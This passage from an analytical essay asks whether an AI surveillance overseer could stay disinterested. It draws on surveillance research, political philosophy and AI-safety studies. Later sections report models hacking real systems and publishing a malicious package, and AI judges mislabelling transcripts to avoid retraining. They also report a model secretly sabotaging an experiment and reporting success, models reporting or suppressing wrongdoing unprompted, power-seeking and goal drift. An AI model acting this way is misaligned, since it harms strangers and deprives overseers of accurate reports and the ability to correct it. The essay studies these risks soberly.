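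Something like this already happens where information is easy to share and hard to fake. More than 21 million American drivers let insurers monitor their driving, for discounts of up to 40 per cent. No law requires Americans to have a credit score, but it is difficult to rent a home or borrow money without one. In China, the private scoring service Zhima Credit says it has more than 700 million authenticated users. In other settings, references still take effort and people exaggerate in them, so not offering one isn't very suspicious. AI assistants that recorded most of a person's day could remove both obstacles.

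The AI Frontiers essay argues that privacy laws can't prevent this, because they don't stop people from sharing their own data. That seems too pessimistic, since a law can restrict the people who receive the data. Since 2008, the United States has generally prohibited employers and health insurers from asking people for genetic information or using it in decisions about them. A healthy applicant gains little by volunteering a DNA test to an employer who can't legally use it, so other applicants have less reason to do the same. Such a law would be harder to enforce in dating, where nobody has to explain why they turned someone down.

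## Does being watched do harm if the watcher never abuses it?

A law can stop an employer from using what a camera or an AI assistant has recorded, but the person recorded still knows that the recording exists. She may read, say and do less as a result, even if nobody ever misuses it. If that harm is serious, it disproves the third step of the interest claim, that nothing else about surveillance does as much damage as the watchers' pursuit of their own ends. Some philosophers go further and think that surveillance can wrong people who haven't changed their behaviour.

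### The panopticon

In the 1780s the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham proposed a prison that a single inspector could control. The cells would form a ring around a central tower. Light from outside would make every inmate visible, while blinds in the tower would hide the inspector. He couldn't watch everybody at once, but no inmate could tell when he was looking, so each would have to behave as if he always was. Bentham called the building a panopticon, from the Greek for "all-seeing", and thought the same plan would suit factories, schools and hospitals. He also wanted the public to be able to enter the tower, to keep the inspector from misbehaving.

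The French philosopher Michel Foucault made the panopticon a model of modern power in *Discipline and Punish* (1975). He argued that people who expect to be seen begin to police themselves, so those in charge need very little force. It makes no difference who is in the tower or why. A nosy visitor, a spiteful child or a philosopher studying human nature would have the same effect on the inmates. An empty tower would too, provided the inmates didn't know it was empty.

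If Foucault is right, putting a disinterested AI in the tower would change nothing for the people in the cells. But Bentham's inmates know that somebody will punish them for what the inspector sees, and that surely matters to them even if the inspector's motives don't. Foucault's argument therefore doesn't show that people would still censor themselves if they were sure nobody would ever use the record against them.

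### What people stopped reading after Snowden

Edward Snowden's disclosures in June 2013 gave researchers a way to measure self-censorship, because the public suddenly learned about NSA programmes that had been running for years. In surveys, many people said that they had become more careful. Of the American writers questioned by PEN America, a writers' organisation, 28 per cent said they had curtailed or avoided some online activity. But people tend to exaggerate their concern about privacy when asked, so records of what they did are better evidence.

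Marthews and Tucker (2014), in *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior*, compared Google searches for 282 terms in 11 countries before and after the disclosures. Many of the terms came from a list that the US Department of Homeland Security uses to monitor social media, and independent raters judged each term's sensitivity. Searches for certain sensitive terms fell by about 5 per cent. Some people on Twitter said that Americans had stopped searching for forbidden words, which StatsChat's *Who's afraid of the NSA?* (2014) called a wild exaggeration.

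The kinds of searches that fell are more informative than the size of the fall. According to Priceonomics, Americans did not cut back on embarrassing searches, such as those for escorts, although users in other countries did. If Americans had simply disliked being watched, they should have avoided embarrassing subjects too. They seem instead to have worried about what their government might do to them, which fits the interest claim fairly well, though the behaviour of foreign users fits it less well.

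The Google data ended in December 2013, so they can't show whether the change lasted. Some people may also have typed the same words into another search engine. A similar study by Sören Preibusch, using data from Microsoft's Bing, found that people's habits changed immediately but soon went back to normal.

Penney (2016), in *Chilling Effects*, tracked Wikipedia readership over a longer period. He chose 48 articles that matched the Department of Homeland Security's terrorism keywords, such as "dirty bomb" and "suicide attack", and counted their monthly views from January 2012 to August 2014. Average monthly views fell from 2.78 million before the disclosures to 2.25 million afterwards.

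A simple average could mislead if the number of readers was already changing, so Penney fitted this equation to the monthly totals:

*views = a + b × t + c × D + e × s*

Here *t* is the number of months since the study began, *D* is 0 before the disclosures and 1 after them, and *s* is the number of months since the disclosures. The coefficient *b* is the original trend, *c* is any sudden jump or fall, and *e* is any change in the trend. Penney found a sudden fall of about 694,000 views, just under 25 per cent of the total for May 2013. The articles had been gaining about 41,000 views a month before the disclosures, and they lost about 26,000 a month afterwards.

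These figures leave out the article on Hamas, because two wars in Gaza had greatly increased its readership. With it included, the sudden fall was larger, at over 30 per cent, but the change in the trend was no longer statistically significant. The evidence for an immediate effect is therefore stronger than the evidence for a lasting one.

Views of English Wikipedia as a whole also dropped by about 15 per cent that June, so Penney thinks the disclosures might account for only about 10 percentage points of the fall. A comparison group of 25 articles on subjects like security agencies, which readers had less reason to avoid, showed little change. However, the Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 probably led many people to read about terrorism that spring, and some of the later decline may just have been their interest fading.

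Even a 10 per cent fall would matter, because reading an encyclopedia is legal and voters need to know something about terrorism to judge what their government does about it. This harm would also occur without any official misusing anybody's records.

### Thirty years after the Stasi

Surveillance can also change how people treat one another. *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch, 2021) compares neighbouring East German counties on opposite sides of a Stasi district border. The Stasi's district offices differed in how heavily they recruited, so these counties could have very different numbers of informers while being similar in most other ways. Simply comparing places with more and fewer informers would be unreliable, because the Stasi may have recruited more people in places that already had problems.

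After reunification, people in the more heavily watched places trusted one another and institutions less. They had lower incomes, were more exposed to unemployment and were less likely to be self-employed. An earlier version, *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (2016), also found that they took part in fewer social activities and more of them moved away during the 1990s and 2000s.

The study can't separate the effect of being watched from the effect of what the Stasi did with the information, which included secretly wrecking people's careers and friendships. Many East Germans also learned after 1990 that the informer had been a friend or colleague. An AI overseer that needed no informers would spare people this betrayal, so it might do less damage to trust between neighbours. Its effect on trust in the government that installed it is harder to guess.

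In the studies of Google, Wikipedia and East Germany, people were afraid of a government that had its own interests and the power to punish them. None of the studies can show how people would behave if they knew the watcher had no interests of its own.

### Do people mind a machine less?

Psychologists have compared human and machine watchers directly, mostly at work, and have reached conflicting results.

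In *Humans judge, algorithms nudge*, Raveendhran and Fast (2021) ran five experiments with 3,499 people, who accepted tracking more readily when an algorithm did it. In the first, 117 students chose between two versions of an app that would track their behaviour during a practice test. Both collected the same information and promised the same improvement, but in one a human analyst looked at the data. About 79 per cent chose the version run only by an algorithm. In the second, 215 business students considered two similar jobs at companies that made staff wear badges to record their social interactions. They preferred the company where an algorithm analysed the data, mainly because they expected to feel less judged and therefore freer.

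The students preferred being tracked by an algorithm to being tracked by a human analyst, but they were not keen on either company. On a scale from 1 to 7, their willingness to take the job averaged 3.5 with the algorithm and 2.7 with the analyst. When Raveendhran and Fast repeated the experiment with a third company that tracked nobody, people liked that one best.

In another experiment, they asked 1,063 people to imagine working for a consulting firm. With no monitoring, 82 per cent liked their situation, compared with about 41 per cent when a human analyst watched them and 47 per cent when an algorithm did. Replacing the analyst with an algorithm therefore reversed only about 15 per cent of the drop. The firm still received whatever the algorithm found, so some of the remaining drop may have come from distrust of the employer.

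Schlund and Zitek (2024), in *Algorithmic versus human surveillance leads to lower perceptions of autonomy*, found that people objected more to monitoring by AI than by a human. They asked 157 students on a video call to think of themes for an amusement park while either a research assistant or an "AI Technology Feed" (really another account on the call) monitored them. After three minutes, the watcher told every group that it wasn't producing enough ideas. Later, 31 per cent of the students with the AI watcher criticised the monitoring, compared with 7 per cent of those with the human. The students with the AI watcher also came up with fewer ideas when working alone on a second task, 6.1 on average against 8.4.

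The research assistant had delivered the message in person, which might have made it seem kinder. Schlund and Zitek therefore repeated the experiment with 117 people, and this time both watchers used a silent account and sent the same written message. The students watched by the AI still felt less free, complained more and produced fewer ideas.

The conflict seems to come mainly from what people think the watching is for. In Schlund and Zitek's last experiment, 814 people imagined working in a call centre that reviewed a sample of their calls. They felt less free with an algorithm than with a human reviewer when the firm was evaluating them, but there was no significant difference when it only wanted to help them improve. The trackers in Raveendhran and Fast's studies mostly gave people feedback about themselves.

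But the purpose can't explain everything. Raveendhran and Fast told some participants that the company would use the data in decisions about staff, and those people still accepted the algorithm slightly more readily than the human. The activity being monitored may also matter, because people seem to fear that a human will think badly of them and that a machine will misunderstand them. Raveendhran and Fast's badges recorded conversations at work, which people might be embarrassed for a colleague to examine. Someone who has gone quiet while trying to think of a theme park worries instead that a machine will mistake thinking for laziness.

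Recent research supports the second part of this explanation. Van Zoonen, von Bonsdorff and van der Heijden (2025), in *Algorithmic surveillance and workers’ compliance*, surveyed 435 European online workers three times. They argue that whether workers comply or resist often depends on "decontextualization", in which software judges what somebody did without the circumstances that explain it. A review, *The algorithmic management paradox*, concludes that workers react badly when monitoring feels like distrust or automatic punishment, and much less badly when it feels like help. It also reports that electronic monitoring is generally associated with more stress and less satisfaction, and that there is little evidence it makes people work better.

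An AI overseer looking for crimes would be evaluating people, so Schlund and Zitek's results are probably the better guide to how people would feel about it. A more capable AI would misunderstand people less often, and they might come to trust it. They might also start to feel judged by it, as they do by a person who understands them.

### An experiment that could settle the matter

None of these experiments varied the watcher's motive. *Perceived Algorithmic Care Intensity and Older Adults’ Autonomy in Community Smart Care* comes closer, because it asks 255 older people in Hangzhou, China, to imagine a monitoring system meant to look after them. But it compares more intensive with less intensive care, and the motive is kind in both.

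A better test would give volunteers a web browser to use for several months and assign them at random to one of four groups:

1. Nobody records what they read.
2. A human official can read their history and earns a bonus for each suspicious person he reports.
3. An AI reads their history and reports suspicious people to the same official.
4. An AI reads their history but can report only evidence of a planned killing. Nobody can see the history or change the AI's instructions.

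The researchers would then count how often people read about lawful but sensitive subjects, such as abortion or extremist politics. If the interest claim is right about chilling effects, people in the fourth group should read about these subjects about as freely as people in the first. If they are as cautious as the second group, being watched must be enough by itself to deter people. A result between the two would show how much of the harm a disinterested watcher could remove. The third group matters because it represents the system a government would be most likely to build.

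This would have to be a large experiment. The number of people needed in each group is roughly

*n = 16 / d²*

where *d* is the difference between two groups divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary. Suppose the standard deviation is as large as the average amount of sensitive reading, which is plausible because a few people read a great deal. To detect a 20 per cent reduction reliably, the researchers would need about 400 people per group. To detect a 5 per cent reduction, like the one on Google, they would need about 6,400.

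A bigger difficulty is that the fourth group would have to believe what the researchers told them. Volunteers for such a study also likely don't mind surveillance much. Even a perfect result would apply only to a few months under a promise the researchers kept, whereas people living under a government have to think about who will be in charge in 20 years.

### Can a machine invade privacy?

The American judge Richard Posner argued in the *Washington Post* in 2005 that computers sifting through private messages cannot, as such, invade anyone's privacy, because "a computer is not a sentient being". He thought the sifting protected privacy, since it kept intelligence officers from reading most messages. On this view, an innocent person whom the software never flags loses no privacy.

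Two scholars accept much of Posner's premise but not his relaxed conclusion. One of them, the legal scholar Matthew Tokson, agrees that people lose little privacy when only a machine handles their messages. American courts had often treated information given to a company's computers as if the customer had shown it to another person, which made it easier for the police to get without a warrant. Tokson argues that information no human has seen is still private and that the law should go on protecting it.

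The philosopher Kevin Macnish compares stored data to a diary left in a café. If a stranger finds it and never opens it, the owner has lost control of the diary but not her privacy. So Macnish thinks privacy is the wrong objection to data that nobody has looked at. Collecting the data can still be wrong, because it makes people afraid and exposes them to whoever may look at it later. Thomsen (2019), in *The teleological account of proportional surveillance*, quotes Macnish's list of twelve ways in which surveillance can do harm, including fear of control, loss of trust and uniform behaviour. Abuse of power appears in only one item, alongside human error. Thomsen complains that the list is rather ad hoc, and some items overlap, but several plainly don't require a watcher with bad motives.

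Posner was writing about software that looked for names and phone numbers. *Privacy and Human-AI Relationships* (Register, Khan and colleagues, 2025) draws a distinction that helps with more capable systems. "Weak access" to personal information means merely acquiring it, as a camera does, while "strong access" requires another subject to perceive or understand it. A person may care about strong access for its own sake. She may not want a stranger to read her love letters, for example, even if he will never mention them. Weak access matters because of what may follow, and it can do harm with no human involved, as when an algorithm uses private information to refuse someone a mortgage.

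Philosophers disagree about what strong access requires and whether an AI could have it. If it requires consciousness, Posner's argument may apply to every machine so far. If it requires only understanding a conversation well enough to discuss it, an advanced overseer would probably have it. Designers therefore face a tradeoff, because an overseer needs to understand people's circumstances to avoid accusing innocent ones, but the more it understands, the weaker the argument that nobody is reading.

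The argument also applies only to what the overseer does before it raises an alarm. An overseer that can send the police to somebody's house affects that person, whether or not it is conscious.

### Power that nobody uses

The philosopher Philip Pettit thinks a person can be unfree even if nobody ever interferes with her. In *Republicanism* (1997) he considers a slave whose master is kind and lets him do as he likes. The master could change his mind at any moment, so the slave lives by his permission. Pettit calls this domination and defines freedom as its absence. Even a good ruler dominates his subjects, because they still depend on his goodness. They would be free only if they could force him to respect their interests.

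Surveillance can give somebody this kind of power. In *The Dangers of Surveillance*, Richards (2013) points out that information about people can be used to persuade, blackmail or discriminate against them, and that a government can punish its critics for offences it would ignore in anyone else. Andrew Roberts, a legal scholar who uses Pettit's theory, argues that this power makes the loss of privacy a loss of freedom, even for a person who never finds out they were watched. The philosopher Titus Stahl is more concerned about public debate. He argues that citizens can control a government only if they can form opinions together without its interference, and that a government that stores all their conversations gains power over that process.

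People watched by an AI overseer can be dominated by whoever sets its rules, even if the overseer itself dominates nobody. The overseer might have no will of its own, and Pettit doesn't think that obstacles without a will, such as mountains and storms, dominate people. If a principal can change the overseer's rules, the people being watched depend on the principal's goodwill. If nobody can change the rules, as in Goertzel's plan for an AI nanny, people are subject to the decisions of the programmers who wrote them, and have even less chance of getting those decisions reversed. Pettit's remedy is for the people themselves to control the system on roughly equal terms, and an overseer's lack of interests doesn't give them that control.

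The philosophers Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer reply that power reduces freedom only to the extent that somebody is likely to use it. Kramer imagines a giant who could easily rule the nearby villagers but has no wish to, and goes to live alone in a cave. It seems strange to say that the villagers are unfree because of him. Carter and Kramer can still explain what is wrong with having a kind master. The slave may be able to go to market or insult his master, but he probably can't insult him and then go to market, because the master would stop him. He therefore has fewer combinations of actions open to him than a free person.

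A perfectly disinterested overseer with no principal would be very like Kramer's giant, so Carter and Kramer might see little to fear from it. Pettit would answer that the villagers are merely lucky. No experiment will resolve this disagreement about what freedom is, but it matters less for the systems that governments could actually build. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance each year that someone turns the overseer against the public. Over 50 years, the chance of this happening at least once is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39 per cent. Even if the yearly chance is only 0.1 per cent, the chance over 50 years is about 5 per cent. Even people who think that only the probability matters would have good reason to object, since the abuse could affect the whole population and be difficult to end.

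### Watching in both directions

Surveillance can also protect people from private domination, such as a violent parent's control over a child. Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, described this and other benefits in a 2013 essay for Aeon. A victim too frightened to report abuse would know that it had been recorded, and could use the recording once she was out of the abuser's reach. Bribery and police brutality would become much riskier. Armstrong also expects the police to need fewer powers, because they would not have to search or question people on suspicion if a recording could show who was guilty. Doctors could find the first cases of a pandemic and quarantine a few people rather than a city.

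Armstrong says he would never argue that these benefits outweigh the dangers. He thinks total surveillance may be coming anyway, and that governments won't provide the benefits unless people demand them. Most of the benefits also depend on who can see the recordings. For example, a video of a police beating doesn't help the victim if only the police can watch it.

In a later post on Practical Ethics, Armstrong suggested how to reduce the dangers. He doesn't trust privacy laws, because the governments that enforce them also do much of the spying. He thinks people should instead find out who is using their information, film the police whenever they are on duty and put cameras in company boardrooms. They should also repeal laws that they couldn't bear to see enforced every time, starting with drug laws. He admits that people would need to become much more tolerant of one another's oddities to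 avoid "mindless conformity", and that this would be very hard.

The science fiction writer David Brin had made a similar case in *The Transparent Society* (1998). He imagines two cities full of cameras, one where only the police see the pictures and another where any citizen can look through any camera, including those at police headquarters. He argues that cameras will spread regardless of the law, so people should aim for the second city. In a comment under Armstrong's post, he recommended "sousveillance", or watching the powerful from below, and said that Western societies already value eccentricity enough for it to work.

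Brin's proposal partly answers Pettit, because it gives ordinary people some power over their watchers. The security expert Bruce Schneier objected that the watchers would still have more power. Even if a police officer who demands a citizen's papers has to show their own in return, only the officer can make an arrest.

Opening the cameras to everyone could also make people more guarded. In Raveendhran and Fast's experiment with the consulting firm, people who disliked being monitored were least inclined to quit when an algorithm watched them, more inclined when a stranger did and most inclined when a colleague did. In Brin's second city, anyone's colleagues could be watching. A compromise would be to let the public inspect the overseer's rules, its alarms and the orders officials give it, but not its recordings of private citizens. This would do more to expose an abusive principal than to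 help an abused child, who would still need the overseer to report the abuse.

### Tyranny with a clear conscience

The writer C. S. Lewis thought that disinterested rulers might be worse than selfish ones. In *The Humanitarian Theory of Punishment* (1949), he objected to treating crime as an illness. A judge who believes in just deserts has to stop when the criminal has suffered enough, but an expert who wants to cure him can hold him until the expert alone decides he is cured. Lewis suggested that "a tyranny sincerely exercised for the good of its victims" might be the most oppressive kind, because a reformer with a clear conscience has no reason to stop, whereas a robber baron sometimes gets tired or has enough money.

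Lewis reverses the interest claim by arguing that selfishness limits cruelty. This is a serious objection to an overseer whose job is to make people healthy, virtuous or safe, because there is always more to do and a machine never tires, but it has much less force against one that only reports planned bombings. Lewis also offers little evidence that selfish rulers do less harm. Soviet officials killed more people partly because they feared for themselves and asked for larger execution quotas as protection.

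In *All Watched Over* (Windows on Theory, 2026), Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard who also works on AI safety at OpenAI, argues on political grounds that no single party should be in charge, including an AI with a good character. The title comes from a 1967 Richard Brautigan poem that imagines people "all watched over by machines of loving grace". Barak notes that the Californian hobbyists who loved the poem in the 1970s wanted small computers that would free people from governments and big companies. Today the phrase suggests a powerful AI looking after humanity like a parent, which Barak compares to a benevolent dictator.

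Barak accepts that AI is dangerous but distrusts the use of danger to justify control. Soviet spies really were in America during Senator McCarthy's 1950s campaign against communists, and the NSA really was looking for terrorists when Snowden worked there. Barak thinks people later realised the loss of freedom had not been worth it in either case. He credits America's success to checks and balances rather than the virtue of its presidents, and wants people to build AI so that power over it is widely shared.

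Barak's examples are less helpful if the danger is much greater. They involve spies and terrorists who could not have destroyed civilisation, but Bostrom's argument for surveillance is about weapons that could. Barak replies only that trying to eliminate every risk would fail and would take away people's liberty. He doesn't explain how a society with widely shared AI would stop the few people who would use such a weapon.

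Checks and balances also require somebody to be able to correct the overseer or switch it off. If voters and courts have that power, a frightened majority or an ambitious president may try to use it to point the overseer at new targets. If nobody has it, the public has to hope that the overseer was right from the start and will stay right.

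## Could an AI overseer stay disinterested?

The second step of the interest claim is that an AI overseer would not have the goals that made human watchers abusive. This could be false, because the job itself might give the overseer goals of its own, or its goals might change after people had come to rely on it.

### Interests that come with the job

Suppose a government tells an overseer to keep the number of undetected bomb plots as low as possible. More cameras and everybody's medical records would help. Being switched off for repairs would hinder it, because somebody might plant a bomb in the meantime. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's version of this point: "you can't fetch coffee if you're dead". The government never told the overseer to seek data, reach or survival, but all three help it do what it was told.

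This is the task interest that Goertzel's critics, citing Omohundro, warned him about. Bostrom calls the general idea the instrumental convergence thesis. *The Veto Variable* (2026) lists his examples of subgoals that would help with almost any goal: surviving, keeping one's goals unchanged, becoming more intelligent, and gaining better technology and more resources.

*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019), by Alexander Turner and colleagues, formalised part of this. It defines an agent's power in a situation as how well the agent could do from there, averaged over a wide range of goals. It proves that in many environments the best plan for most goals leads towards situations with more power. Suppose, for example, that a machine can let somebody switch it off, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and choose among nine others. If its goal is picked at random, each of the ten outcomes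 is equally likely to be the best for that goal, so there is a nine in ten chance that the machine does best by staying on.

Philosophers have objected that the case for AI power-seeking proves less than it seems to. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that neither the informal arguments nor the theorems establish a thesis strong enough to support fears of an AI catastrophe. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) points out that often nobody can rank an agent's options by how much power they give, and in those cases the thesis doesn't predict what the agent will do. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow finds that random desires only bias an agent towards certain choices, though these include keeping its desires and leaving its options open.

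These objections are weaker when applied to an overseer than to AI in general, because an overseer's goal isn't random. Reading people's diaries would help a system prevent crimes but wouldn't help it play chess. An overseer could also do harm without seizing power, by recommending more surveillance every year with good evidence that more would help.

Designers could avoid much of this by giving the overseer a narrower task. A system that only answers whether a given video shows someone building a bomb, and is rewarded in training only for that answer, has no obvious use for more cameras. Punishing an ambitious system whenever it seeks power is riskier, because it may learn to seek power where nobody is looking.

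Some experimental evidence suggests that a goal can be enough to make an AI behave badly. In 2025 Anthropic gave AI models goals in simulated companies and closed off every ethical way of achieving them. Nobody told the models to cause harm, but they "consistently chose harm over failure". They preferred ethical methods when any were available.

### The cybersecurity incidents

In 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into real computer systems during tests of their hacking skills. In these "capture the flag" exercises, a model has to break into a target machine and find a hidden piece of information. The models were told they had no internet access, but they did because somebody had misconfigured the tests. Anthropic's September assessment covers four incidents involving four models and seven runs.

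In the worst incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public library from which most Python software comes. To publish it, the model needed an account, which required an email address, which seemed to require a phone number. It looked for cryptocurrency only to buy a number, and eventually found a free email service instead. Fifteen outside systems installed the package. One leaked its login details, and the model used them to get into a security company's database.

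The model kept writing that the internet it had reached was simulated. Anthropic largely accepted this explanation in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026), but later found reasons to doubt it. Researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the same evidence one piece at a time, and the copies judged 79 per cent of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly said so about 1 per cent of the time.

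The researchers then replayed the moment when the model committed to its plan, with stronger evidence that the target was real. The model acknowledged that the target might be real in about 88 per cent of replays, up from 11 per cent, but went ahead just as often. It gave up that route only when a message explicitly stated that the machine was live on the public internet.

None of these models was working as an overseer. They had been instructed to attack something, the usual safeguards were off, and Anthropic found no other incident as serious in a scan of about 481 million transcripts. So the incidents are weak evidence of how often an overseer would do something similar. But Anthropic found no goal beyond the assigned task and no attempt to hide what the models had done. They were about as disinterested as a defender of the interest claim could ask for, and they still harmed strangers.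 An overseer that had settled on a suspect might explain away his alibi in the same way.

Two of the other models behaved in ways that suggest a partial remedy. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its exercise impossible and tried to quit eight times, but the quit command didn't work. Another model lost its target when the test machine shut down. When researchers replayed that moment and told the model it could stop without penalty, it always stopped within four turns. An overseer should have a safe way to report that it has run out of enemies, which the NKVD's officers lacked.

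### What an update can change

An overseer would need regular updates as laws, technology and slang changed, and any update could accidentally alter its aims. (A builder could also plant a secret loyalty.) Mythos 5 shows how easily accidental changes can happen. Anthropic trained two versions, one with a few impossible tasks that rewarded it only for accepting failure and one without them. The version without them did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the usual variation between training runs, and staff found that version much more usable. Anthropic chose it and now considers leaving out the tasks a mistake. After the incidents, Anthropic also raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned AI from very low to low, according to a later Anthropic system card.

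Suppose each update has a 1 per cent chance of corrupting the overseer without anyone noticing. The chance that it is still faithful after 100 updates is

*0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37*

If audits catch nine in ten corruptions and the developer reverses them, the risk per update falls to 0.1 per cent, and the chance becomes

*0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90*

With weekly updates, a government would reach that point in about two years.

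The 1 per cent is invented, and the calculation assumes that every update carries the same risk, that one bad update doesn't make another more likely, and that corruption missed by the first audit is never found. The last assumption may be too pessimistic. If every later audit had an independent nine-in-ten chance of finding old corruption, the overseer would be corrupt only about 0.1 per cent of the time. But repeating an audit doesn't help if the auditors have overlooked a whole type of failure. Anthropic had never tested a hacking exercise that looked partly real and had no permitted solution, so it could have repeated its old tests on Mythos 5 without discovering this problem.

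### Long service under pressure

An overseer's aims could also change between updates, while it was working, which researchers call goal drift. In *Technical Report*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) tested for this by having four AI models manage a simulated investment fund. Each model had instructions either to maximise profits or to minimise carbon emissions. Over 30 simulated quarters, it received emails and news stories that favoured the other goal but contained no instruction to switch.

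The drift score measures how much less a model invested in the right companies than it did when nobody was pressing it, from 0 (no drift) to 1 (the maximum). Models with a plainly worded profit goal scored between 0.51 and 0.93, and those with an emissions goal between 0.25 and 0.37. More emphatic instructions reduced drift a lot. With extra software support, Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept almost perfectly to its goal through more than 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) in the hardest setting.

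Newer models do much better. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the test and found essentially no drift in any model except the old GPT-4o mini. They then had the newer models take over a fund that GPT-4o mini had already steered away from its goal. Several continued in the same direction. Others recognised the correct goal but didn't fully return to it, and only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently across the experiments. An overseer that behaved perfectly when starting fresh might therefore go wrong after reading the case files of a predecessor that had drifted.

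A model's own recent actions can have a similar effect. When Anthropic's researchers reminded Mythos 5 which systems it was allowed to touch, it stopped 90 per cent of the time if the reminder was the last thing it read, but only 40 per cent of the time if it had taken three more turns since then. A rule at the top of an overseer's instructions might therefore have little effect by the end of a long investigation.

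### Taking sides

Many companies already use AI models as judges, to grade other models' answers or to screen job applicants. These judges tend to favour their own writing, which researchers call self-preference bias. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) examines this bias in recruitment, where it could keep someone from getting a job.

A model's bias toward its own answers is hard to measure, because the model may prefer an answer that really is better, as *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) warns. The bias may also be a preference for AI-written text in general. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) reanalyses an earlier experiment and finds that models share this preference, with no detectable extra preference for their own text. An overseer with the same preference might find a suspect who had a chatbot polish her statement more credible than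 one who wrote her own. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) finds that telling an LLM judge who wrote a text can also bias its verdict in either direction.

A judge is partial in a more serious way when it cares about the consequences of its verdict. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) gave AI judges 18 transcripts in which a Claude model had refused an order on moral grounds. Some orders were to help with a system for watching citizens or classifying them politically, and others were to help with experiments designed to distress AI systems. The judges had to say only whether the model had followed its orders, and the correct answer was always no.

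The researchers told the judges that developers would use each "no" to train future models not to refuse in this way. Five Claude judges then made 90 attempts each and gave the wrong answer in 62 to 86 per cent of them. When the researchers said instead that developers would use a "yes" to discourage the behaviour, Claude Opus 4.8's error rate on the same transcripts fell from 74 per cent to 3 per cent. In its reasoning, Opus 4.8 described an honest label as "training future versions of me to avoid doing what I just did".

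These judges were given only a narrow question, a design meant to keep an overseer from acquiring interests, but they also considered the consequences of their answers. Clearer definitions reduced the errors to between 7 and 23 per cent of attempts, partly because some judges then declined to answer. Some still gave false answers even when they had an official option to decline.

A judge that lied to protect a refusal to spy on dissidents would be falsifying its reports because it disliked the consequences. Many people would sympathise with that lie, but the judge might next lie for a cause they like less. Judges from other companies did this much less, and the reported error rates ranged from 1 to 14 per cent. That doesn't show they are more honest, because Lynch and colleagues deliberately chose subjects that Claude models care about.

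Models can also side with other AI systems. In another of these simulations, Gemini 3.1 Pro objected to an experiment that would remove another model's ability to report on its inner states, and secretly sabotaged it in 11 of 20 runs. In one run, it replaced the crucial data with zeros and reported that everything had gone well. Nearly all the other models that interfered told their human colleagues.

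### Too eager to report

An overseer might also stay loyal to its purpose and pursue it too hard. Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, a report on the model's safety testing, said that the model sometimes locked users out of their systems or sent mass emails to journalists and the police, as VentureBeat reported. It did so when it found evidence of serious wrongdoing and had instructions to "take initiative". Other companies' models did similar things. *Recreating Theo's SnitchBench with LLM* (Willison, 2025) describes tests by the programmer Theo Browne. In one scenario that invited bold action, the tests recorded contact with the government in 77.8 per cent of runs.

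Anthropic investigated the causes later that year by giving seven models office work in fictional companies and hiding evidence of misconduct among the files. It changed one feature of the scenario at a time. Removing the instruction to act independently reduced reporting the most. Models also reported less when the company's leaders weren't involved. But they sometimes tried to alert outsiders even when the supposed crime was harmless, such as putting sugar in sweets or pouring clean water into the sea. Anthropic suggests that they may have been following the pattern of a whistleblower story rather than trying to reduce harm.

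By the summer of 2026 this behaviour had become rare in at least one demanding test. Lynch and colleagues put 13 models in a fictional AI company that was about to publish misleading safety results. The models sent confidential information outside the company in 9 of 260 runs. Some models used less direct methods. In an earlier version of the test, Claude Opus 4.5's emails were blocked, so it gave a nervous employee the evidence and helped her write a post to alert researchers elsewhere.

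Other models have the opposite fault. *I must delete the evidence* (Rivasseau and Fung, 2026) tested 16 models in a scenario where the truth would hurt a company's profits, and most chose to suppress evidence of fraud and violence. Whether a model reports wrongdoing therefore depends heavily on its instructions and training, and the principal can adjust both.

People also disagree about how willing an AI overseer should be to report people. OpenAI's published rules say that its models must not act as "an enforcer of laws or morality" on their own initiative. *Whistleblowing and the machine* (2026) argues that whistleblowing by AI agents needs protection and should perhaps be compulsory. An overseer could hardly follow OpenAI's rule, since its job is to report people. Someone would have to train it to report some things readily and others never, and the sugar and clean water examples suggest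 that it might not always tell them apart.

### One model in every office

When a human official goes wrong, thousands of colleagues may still be doing their jobs properly. A government with an AI overseer would probably use copies of one model everywhere. If a country has 10,000 officers, each with an independent 1 per cent chance of being corrupt, it will almost always have between 70 and 130 corrupt officers. If it replaces them with 10,000 copies of a model that has a 1 per cent chance of being corrupt, there is a 99 per cent chance that none of the copies are corrupt and a 1 per cent chance that all of them are.

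The average is 100 in both cases, so the two systems would be about equally bad for abuses that an officer commits alone, such as blackmail. But a purge needs most of the officers to take part. Independent corruption would almost never produce that many, whereas if the model were corrupt, every officer would be, and there would be no honest colleagues to notice. In one of the 2026 incidents, four separate runs of Claude Opus 4.7 all mistook the same real company for their fictional target.

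This comparison overstates the independence of human officials, who train together and obey the same orders, as the Stasi's officers did when they destroyed people's lives. Copies of a model can also behave differently once they have read different files, so not every fault would appear in every copy. When developers find a fault in the model, they can correct it in all 10,000 offices in a day. Using several companies' models would spread the risk, although such models share many mistakes.

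### An overseer that cannot change

To prevent drift, Goertzel's proposed AI nanny would strongly resist changes to its goals for up to 200 years. This would hinder good changes as well as bad ones. Sex between men was a crime in England until 1967, so an overseer with the law of 1950 built into its goals would still be reporting male couples today, even though it had nothing to gain from doing so.

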